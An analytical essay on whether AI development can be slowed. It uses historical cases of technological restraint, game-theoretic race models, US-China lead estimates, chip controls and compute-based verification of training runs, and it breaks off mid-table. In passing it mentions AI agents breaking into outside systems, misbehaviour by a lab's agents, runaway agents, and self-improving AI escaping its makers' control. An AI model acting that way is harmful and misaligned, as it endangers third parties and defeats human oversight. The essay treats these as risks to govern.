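In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. On a Saturday morning that December, the French government asked Marcel Boiteux, the head of the state electricity company EDF, to say by noon how many reactors EDF needed and could build. He answered that EDF could manage no more than six or seven a year. He and his colleagues assumed that officials would ask for that many in the hope of getting about four, but the government ordered six or seven. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2023) records Dominique Voynet, a Green politician, former environment minister and critic of nuclear power, quoting this account from Boiteux's memoirs to a parliamentary inquiry.

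Prime minister Pierre Messmer gave a television address about the nuclear plan on 6 March 1974, according to the activist text *De Messmer à Macron, le discours du nucléaire*, from Pièces et main d'œuvre. Parliament never voted on the plan. The government owned the electricity company EDF, which could borrow the money and start building. In August 1974 Georges Frêche, a Socialist deputy, asked the prime minister in writing whether parliament would have a say. Ministers had three months to reply, but after nine months he still had no answer. He complained that the energy debate the government had since scheduled would not end in a vote. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1975) records the chairman's reply that a prompt answer might not have led to a vote either. The industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, then told deputies that France's own resources met only about a quarter of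 its energy needs, and mocked the "new priests of zero growth".

About 175,000 people took part in ten demonstrations against nuclear power in France between 1975 and 1977. At the last large demonstration, a police grenade killed a protester near the site of Superphénix, an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The protesters had few allies in high office. The Gaullists had started the nuclear programme, and the Communist Party and the largest trade union supported it. The Socialists had doubts, but after winning the presidency in 1981 they paused work at several sites, held a debate and resumed most of the work.

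They did cancel a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where residents had fought it for three years. The Greens also secured the closure of Superphénix as part of their agreement with the Socialists when they joined a Socialist-led government in 1997. French opponents won local refusals and, 20 years late, one national decision, while nuclear power grew to supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

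### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal resembles a halt to AI development because both countries would have kept their existing weapons but added no new ones.

The freeze campaign became one of the largest protest movements in American history. As many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 but passed one by 278 to 149 the following May. The resolution was not binding, though, and later the same month the House released money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

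President Ronald Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, and his Democratic challenger in 1984, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote. Polls had put support for the freeze at around 70%, so if voters resembled the people polled, at least 29% of them must have supported the freeze but voted for Reagan. The 2026 midterms showed a similar gap between opinions and votes on AI.

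The movement did influence what followed. Congress cut the number of MX missiles it would allow from 100 to 50. Growing protests in western Europe against new American missiles there helped bring about Reagan's offer, in November 1981, to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his advisers liked the offer partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. But a change of leadership in Moscow turned the offer into a treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to in 1987. The treaty destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and lasted until 2019.

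The Dutch case shows how much the second step mattered. More than half a million people marched in The Hague in October 1983, and a petition against the missiles collected 3.75 million signatures, equal to about a quarter of the population. The Dutch government still agreed to take the missiles, but they never arrived because the treaty came first.

The nuclear freeze campaign had a chance to block weapons funding in each annual defence budget, but it could not divide the people who decided on defence, because most leaders in both parties believed that nuclear weapons prevented a Soviet attack. By contrast, senators who came to doubt the supersonic airliner could vote against it without worrying that they were endangering the country.

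### GM crops on American farms

In the United States, companies could sell GM crops without a new law. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests would cover biotechnology, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said that most GM foods would need no special approval. In 1996 farmers first planted soybeans that could survive a common weedkiller. By 2014, GM varieties covered more than 90% of the land planted with soybeans, maize and cotton.

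In the United States, genetically modified crops made weeding easier for farmers, who had adopted them widely before most shoppers had heard of them. Food made from the crops carried no label, so shoppers who objected could not easily avoid it, and supermarkets had less reason to worry than those in Europe. The country had also had no food scandal comparable to mad cow disease.

Opponents therefore campaigned mostly for labels on genetically modified food, which about nine in ten Americans supported in polls. In September 2012, a poll found 61% of Californian voters in favour of a ballot measure to require them. Seed and food companies spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what its supporters had, and warned that it would raise grocery bills. In November it lost with 48.6% of the vote. A similar measure in Oregon lost by 837 votes in 2014. Poll majorities for restraining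 AI may shrink in the same way after months of advertisements about the cost.

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law for genetically modified food that took effect in July 2016. Within the month, Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that lets companies provide the information through a code that shoppers have to scan with a phone. The food industry had long opposed compulsory labels, but it accepted a mild federal law to get rid of Vermont's strict one. Companies that want Congress to preempt state AI laws are hoping for a similar exchange.

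Opponents did better when a company's customers took their side. Monsanto dropped two GM crops that no official had banned. Around 2000, McDonald's and other big buyers told their suppliers they did not want GM potatoes, and Monsanto soon stopped selling them. It gave up on GM wheat in 2004, after buyers in Japan and Europe warned that they might stop buying American wheat. Many farmers who happily planted GM soybeans feared losing those exports.

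### The machine-breakers

In 1811, stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames at night, in the name of an invented leader called Ned Ludd. These Luddites were mostly fighting employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods at low wages. Most did not object to the machinery itself, since their trade had used knitting frames for two centuries. In Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth objected more directly to the machines that replaced them.

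Few working men could vote, Manchester and Leeds had no members of Parliament of their own, and trade unions were illegal. The cloth finishers had still tried legal methods first. They collected money for lawyers to get a law from the 1550s enforced, which banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of the cloth. But Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. In 1812 the Nottinghamshire knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the Commons, but the Lords rejected it.

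The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Some stocking makers had won higher wages for a while, but the cloth finishers lost completely. By their own count, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, when about a third of the 3,378 finishers had no work. In 1816, in one of the last big raids, men wrecked more than 50 machines at a lace factory in Loughborough, and its owner moved the business to Devon.

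The Luddites could not vote out the politicians who repealed their legal protection. Their failure, often cited as proof that resisting technology is futile, is therefore poor evidence about democracy and better evidence of what happens when the people a machine harms have no say in government. But the outcome also depended on how valuable the machine was. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England, who could not vote either, destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and many farmers did without them for years because hand labour was cheap.

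### Who remembers the technologies that nobody built?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people often choose not to pursue technologies that they could. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists about ten fields that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed down for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

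Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has gathered a longer list. In his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he includes a planned bomb, never built, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and Vietnam-era weather-control programmes that treaties ended. He also notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Elsewhere he counts about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation.

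He argues that we underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned technologies get little attention while failures of arms control are remembered. When a government drops a weapon because of its risks, historians may also misread the motive and assume that the weapon would never have worked.

But a search for examples of restraint can't show how often restraint works, because it selects cases where restraint occurred. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* starts by searching for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it might harm other people.

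Suppose opponents fight 200 technologies that have powerful backers and stop 40 of them, a success rate of 20%. If people remember 150 of the 160 that went ahead but only 10 of the 40 that were stopped, opposition will seem to succeed about 6% of the time. A diligent researcher might compile a list of 35 of the 40 stopped technologies, but nobody could work out the success rate from that list because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead.

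The same problem affects explanations. Suppose 21 of the 35 technologies on the list had a visible accident, and so did 96 of the 160 that went ahead. The share would be 60% in both groups, so accidents would have made no difference, though someone who looked only at the list might conclude that they lead to restraint.

Some entries on the lists may not be cases of restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars after the 1900s because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. AI Impacts has investigated three of the cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It has not investigated the longer list of other cases.

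Even in those three cases, it isn't clear that anyone gave up much profit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world and cost a thousandth of that, but no company could charge the world for a cooler climate. The essay calls this uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The uncertainty applies less to AI, since a lab can sell subscriptions.

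### One technology, several countries

Comparing countries that faced the same technology under different politics is a better test of what makes the difference. In 1973 Italy got 75% of its energy from oil and France 69%, and both governments saw nuclear power as a way to reduce their dependence on oil. France built dozens of reactors, while Italy built only a few, which never supplied as much as 5% of its electricity.

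In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues used 266 documents to examine why France and Britain kept nuclear power while Germany and Italy gave it up. They concluded that an accident abroad matters much less than the state of the domestic industry at the time. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country had closed its last plants by 1990. France already got nearly two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and its officials blamed the accident on Soviet mismanagement and continued the nuclear programme.

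French opponents also had fewer ways to intervene. Dei and colleagues contrast France's centralised government and state ownership of the electricity company EDF with referendums and local vetoes in Italy and Germany. The contrast fits Italy better than Germany, which has no national referendums on such questions and phased out nuclear power through parliament. Dei and colleagues are engineers with long experience of the nuclear industry, and they tend to describe public opposition as emotion. But they also criticise the French system, linking it to poor transparency and to a scandal over falsified quality records for reactor parts.

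Four countries are too few to show which of these causes mattered most. France and Britain, which kept their reactors, are also the only two of the four with nuclear weapons, and the links between their military and civilian programmes gave the industry money, trained staff and political protection.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but new construction almost stopped. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes this mostly to safety rules that kept changing during construction. High interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity must have contributed too. Still, conditions placed on a technology can nearly halt new projects, even while existing plants keep running.

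European opponents of GM crops had no better evidence of harm than American opponents did, but they could block approval in a vote, and supermarkets supported them. American opponents had no such vote or supermarket support, and most farm groups wanted the crops.

### Where AI stands

AI resembles the stopped technologies in some ways and those that went ahead in others:

| Factor | Evidence from past cases | AI's position and the reason | What people dispute |
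|---|---|---|---|
| Split among elites | All four stopped technologies lost powerful supporters. French parties mostly stayed together. | Partial. Elites disagree about pace and oversight, but seldom about whether to build. | Whether executives who want a slower pace would accept a law that cost them a lot |
| Accessible veto point | Deadlock kept Zwentendorf shut. EDF needed only the government's consent. | Mixed. A data centre needs permits, but training a model does not. | Whether export law, which the White House used in June 2026, already gives the president a veto |
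| Visible accidents | Fukushima ended nuclear power in Germany but not in France. | Some. AI agents have broken into outside systems, but without mass casualties. | Whether voters see such incidents as warnings about AI or as ordinary hacking |
| Available substitutes | Airline passengers had ordinary jets. French ministers saw imported oil as the main alternative. | Good for people content with today's models, poor for companies that hope to automate more work | How much medicine and science would lose without better models |
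| Military value | Nuclear weapons survived a popular campaign for a freeze. | High, because AI can find weaknesses in software and codes | Whether security agencies will demand faster development or tighter control |
| Large fixed sites | Protesters could gather at Plogoff. GM seed went to thousands of farms. | Favourable to restraint for now, because frontier training needs huge data centres. A finished model is easy to copy. | How long training will need such sites, and whether inspectors could tell it from other computing |
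| Benefits already felt | Hardly anyone had flown on a supersonic airliner. American farmers relied on GM soybeans. | Strong, because more than a billion people use AI | Whether users would miss models that don't exist yet |

The factors have unequal weight and affect each other, so counting the rows for and against restraint would be misleading. For example, an accident matters far more if officials already have the power to act on it and users have an alternative. The evidence is best for veto points and divided elites, which distinguish Europe from America on GM crops and Austria from France on nuclear power. There are fewer clear tests of military value. It does not make restraint impossible, since most governments that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but these governments could often rely on a powerful ally.

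AI's position can also change quickly. In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas judged public aversion to AI to be absent or weak compared with aversion to technologies that countries had given up. By 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Maas also noted that states had found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time and earned nothing along the way. In this respect AI has become harder to abandon, because each new model earns money that helps pay for the next.

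Grace questions whether stopping the most dangerous kind of AI would mean giving up any benefits. If a superintelligent system would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, they would be worse off for building it, and understanding this would be enough to make them stop. Her argument is sound if the danger is that clear. But company leaders disagree about the danger, and an executive who puts the risk at 5% may still think the potential benefits justify it.

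Social disapproval could also slow AI development without a ban. AI Impacts found that climate scientists had kept geoengineering research small largely by treating it as taboo. After the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI research is far too large and well paid for a similar taboo. Disapproval of AI companies that break safety rules seems more achievable. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission, for example, would lose its reputation as well as its licence.

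A licensing law might slow AI more than its text suggests. Regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to be cautious. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain why no one ran a trial that deliberately infected volunteers with covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods, even though such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner. Officials who licensed frontier models would have similar reasons to wait for more testing.

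Limits on sales alone would hold back AI development less than limits on use held back nuclear power, because a frontier lab can keep improving a model that it never sells. When the United States stopped ordering reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

Blocking some AI projects may also achieve less than blocking some nuclear plants. Someone who worries about nuclear waste can reasonably think that two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so blocking half of them achieves half the aim. But AI Impacts points out that a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as effective as America's on nuclear power would be inadequate, because the United States still runs more than 90 reactors.

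## Does competition between companies and countries rule out a slowdown?

Competition limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown. American labs lead Chinese ones by roughly six to nine months. Acting alone, the United States could therefore delay the most capable AI by about that long before China caught up, or perhaps twice as long if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models. A delay of several years would need an agreement with China, and so far the two governments have agreed only on a hotline.

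### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. If AI goes well, each gets 6 when both slow down and 4 when both race. A country that races alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. But if either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

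| 10% risk | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| A races | 9, 1.8 | 3.6, 3.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race and get 3.6, although they could have had 6.

If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, racing loses much of its appeal:

| 50% risk | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
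| A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A should still race if B races, but it now prefers to slow down if B slows down. With these payoffs, each country should slow down if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Inspections could provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections, because a country that trusted its rival to slow down would still race.

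The game changes when the risk of catastrophe reaches 40%, but that threshold depends on invented payoffs. If a catastrophe counts as −90 instead of 0, because extinction is much worse than losing a race, the threshold drops to 4%. If a catastrophe still counts as 0 but racing alone is worth only 7, the threshold drops to about 14%.

A slowdown requires both countries to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 50% and B at 10%, B will race whatever A does, and A will then race too. The first table is the right one for anyone who dismisses the danger, as Trump did in September. So persuading a government that the danger is real can do as much for a slowdown as inspecting its data centres.

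Much of the literature assumes the payoffs in the first table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND study whose title calls the race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show that the usual argument for racing has this form, then reject the argument. They argue that racing makes several kinds of disaster more likely, that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Neither table includes the last effect, because in both the rival's choice doesn't depend on one's own.

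### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race comes from three researchers then at Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four other variables:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
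- µ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster, so *e* is how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own.

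Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

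That is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
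|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Less enmity between teams always makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capability or their own. Knowing gives a weak team a reason to gamble, and a leader with a rival close behind a reason to hurry.

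The result about information is a poor reason for a policy of secrecy, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real teams would need to know about each other's precautions before they could. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

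The model is more useful for explaining why companies might want a law. With two teams, no information and both *e* and µ at 1, each team wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a law made both take every precaution, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5. Neither would take every precaution alone. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulation shapes the incentives that make companies race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to a milder remedy, in which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profits so that losing the race matters less.

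*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that competition itself makes people careless. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to respond to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in a laboratory have much less at stake than governments do, but the finding should still worry anyone who hopes to make AI safer by pushing China further behind.

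### How much time does a lead buy?

Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they succeeded, could "militarily dominate democracies". He had earlier told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that with a two-year lead the United States could perhaps spend six months making its AI safe.

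*Racing to the Precipice* contains almost the same idea as Amodei's version, but also accounts for enmity between the teams. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by cutting corners. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can maintain.

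Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts 16 months. In that time, American labs make eight months' progress instead of 16.

In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *v*) months if the leader moves at a fraction *v* of its full speed. By the time the lead is gone, the leader has been delayed by *L* months, whatever the value of *v*. A gentle slowdown therefore lasts longer than a severe one but produces the same total delay, so Amodei's claim is correct on these assumptions.

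The calculation changes if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying American models, and that half slows down when the Americans do. At half speed in the United States, China then moves at three quarters of its full speed, and the gap closes by only a quarter of a month each month:

| American speed | Eight-month lead lasts, no copying | Eight-month lead lasts, half copying |
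|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 32 months | 64 months |
| Half | 16 months | 32 months |
| Complete stop | 8 months | 16 months |
| Total delay in every case | 8 months | 16 months |

If Chinese labs only copied American ones, they would never overtake them. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, after American progress slowed, Chinese labs could keep learning for months from models already on sale.

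The delay has to be long enough to be useful. In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The present lead would allow less time than that without copying, though 16 months would fall within his range. Lifland, the forecaster who favours a pause, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. The two men disagree about how hard alignment is, and the length of the lead can't settle that. But even Amodei's more modest plan needs either a bigger lead or some Chinese restraint.

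### How far behind is China?

The United States' lead over China is much smaller in models than in compute. Dan Wang estimated in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026) that American labs were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute. In October, Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States had about nine times China's compute but led by only a few months in research.

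Parrack thinks the real advantage is compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because each extra chip helps less. If he is right, an American lab at half speed would do research almost as fast as a Chinese lab at full speed, and the lead would shrink very slowly. The United States could also run far more AI systems than China, even if both had equally good models. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China put half its unit into research, the United States could match that and still have 8.5 units for everything else, 17 times as much as China.

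The gap still amounts to months, which is a weak point in Parrack's case. If American research were nearly twice as fast, the gap should keep growing. Part of the explanation is probably that Chinese labs learn from American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. It argues that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

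Copying therefore shrinks the lead, but it also means the leader would lose less by slowing down. Theft is more dangerous than copying. Parrack warns that China could gain much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and that the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. If so, racing to extend the lead may accomplish little until the labs improve their security, and a slowdown would give them time to do that.

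He also thinks a steadier pace might delay a lab less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company had told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A lab that avoided such setbacks could lose little time by going more slowly, though this argument works for a mild slowdown, not a long one.

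### The few companies that make the chips

According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, China has less compute because of American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital. Chinese labs have responded by trying to get more out of each chip.

The controls are possible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that factories outside the United States make 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. The American share of all chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%.

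This concentration gives governments an unusual way to slow AI down, but the United States can't use it fully without Taiwan and the Netherlands. It also leaves everyone vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A bigger American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. A war would be terrible, and it would probably slow AI more than any law Congress might pass.

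Anthropic wants to enlarge the lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company thinks that closing loopholes in the chip controls and cracking down on distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. By the earlier calculation, that would allow the full "year or two" Amodei wants. But these measures also make China less willing to cooperate.

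### Is there really a race?

Some critics think the AI race is partly a result of talk about one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that, apart from the dangers of an actual race, race rhetoric could itself make rivals insecure, discourage cooperation and so start a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win a race to superintelligence.

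American officials do use the rhetoric of a race with China. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Lawfare collected examples from the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, including a tech lobbyist's argument that state-by-state rules would slow America down in the race. The claim was useful to companies that disliked the laws for other reasons, so it needs checking, but it could still be true.

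Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that opponents of slowing AI development misjudge China's capabilities. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States had more.

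The evidence about China is mixed. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and in July the premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's August targets were for using AI, not for reaching superintelligence.

However, DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The safety commitments also seem to have had a limited effect. The Decoder reported that, by Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations, though Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter controls on them.

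Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good answer to the claim that China is determined to race to superintelligence whatever the United States does. It is weaker against the concern that the United States could lose its lead, because a Chinese lab that only wants to sell better chatbots could still overtake an American lab that had stopped development.

How much this would matter depends on how much advantage a small lead gives. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* describes a leading country that uses AI to automate research and then its factories, which gives it a decisive military advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* instead compares AI to the stealth bomber, which was only slightly better than the planes that rivals of the United States had. Nuclear weapons were different because those rivals had nothing comparable until they got their own. The essay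 makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes enormous overnight.

That exception is now harder to dismiss, because AI already does a good deal of the labs' research. But it isn't a clear reason to race. If AI can improve that fast, the winner may be unable to control it, and the payoffs look more like those in the second table than the first.

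### What could the two countries agree on?

Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and its foreign ministry objected too, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). These reactions do not show that China would refuse a more equal arrangement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to offer mutual limits and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise argues that an American slowdown must come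 with a serious effort to get China to show restraint in return.

The US and China have made a small start on cooperation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, leaving out chip controls. Later that month, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline, which Amodei praised. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other.

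Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

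### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Missile treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that followed the freeze movement, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for many years after signing it.

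Large training runs, like missiles, are harder to hide than germ weapons, so a limit on them would be easier to check. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed AI bill, would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts to finish in 90 days, as much electricity as 45,000 American homes use. This assumes Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, which do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of that capacity. Satellites and electricity records could help to find such a site, and chip makers' sales records could show who had enough chips. Frontier runs are now larger and therefore easier to find.

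But the task gets harder each year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, then after two years the same result would take about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, which is easy to hide among ordinary data centres. An agreement with a fixed limit would slowly stop working. Training and serving customers can also use the same chips. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart without learning either country's commercial or military secrets. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign companies' sales records will cover less of its supply.

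A speed limit on research would be harder to check than a cap on large training runs, because much research consists of small experiments. Evaluators inside the labs could watch for these experiments. China and the United States seem unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their labs, though both might accept a neutral agency.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries agree to go at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed, gaining half a month on the United States each month. If inspectors catch it after four months, an eight-month American lead would have shrunk only to six. China has no lead to protect it, so if the United States cheated for four months, China would fall two months further behind. China therefore needs faster and more reliable checks on American labs than the United States needs on Chinese ones, which American discussions of Chinese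 cheating tend to miss.

### Declarations without the main competitors

The international declarations of November 2026 fall far short of this. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

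Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot compel them to do so, but if governments create an oversight body, it could provide the neutral inspectors that a later treaty would need. Until the United States and China take part, such agreements can affect the race only indirectly, by setting standards that the two countries might adopt later.

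### What voters can decide alone

Many kinds of restraint don't need a foreign government's consent. American voters could get a slowdown of several months without one, because it would fit inside the current lead:

| Measure | Can the United States do it alone? | Effect of foreign competition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a data centre | Yes | The company may build abroad |
| Tests, audits and incident reports | Yes | Very little, unless they cause long delays |
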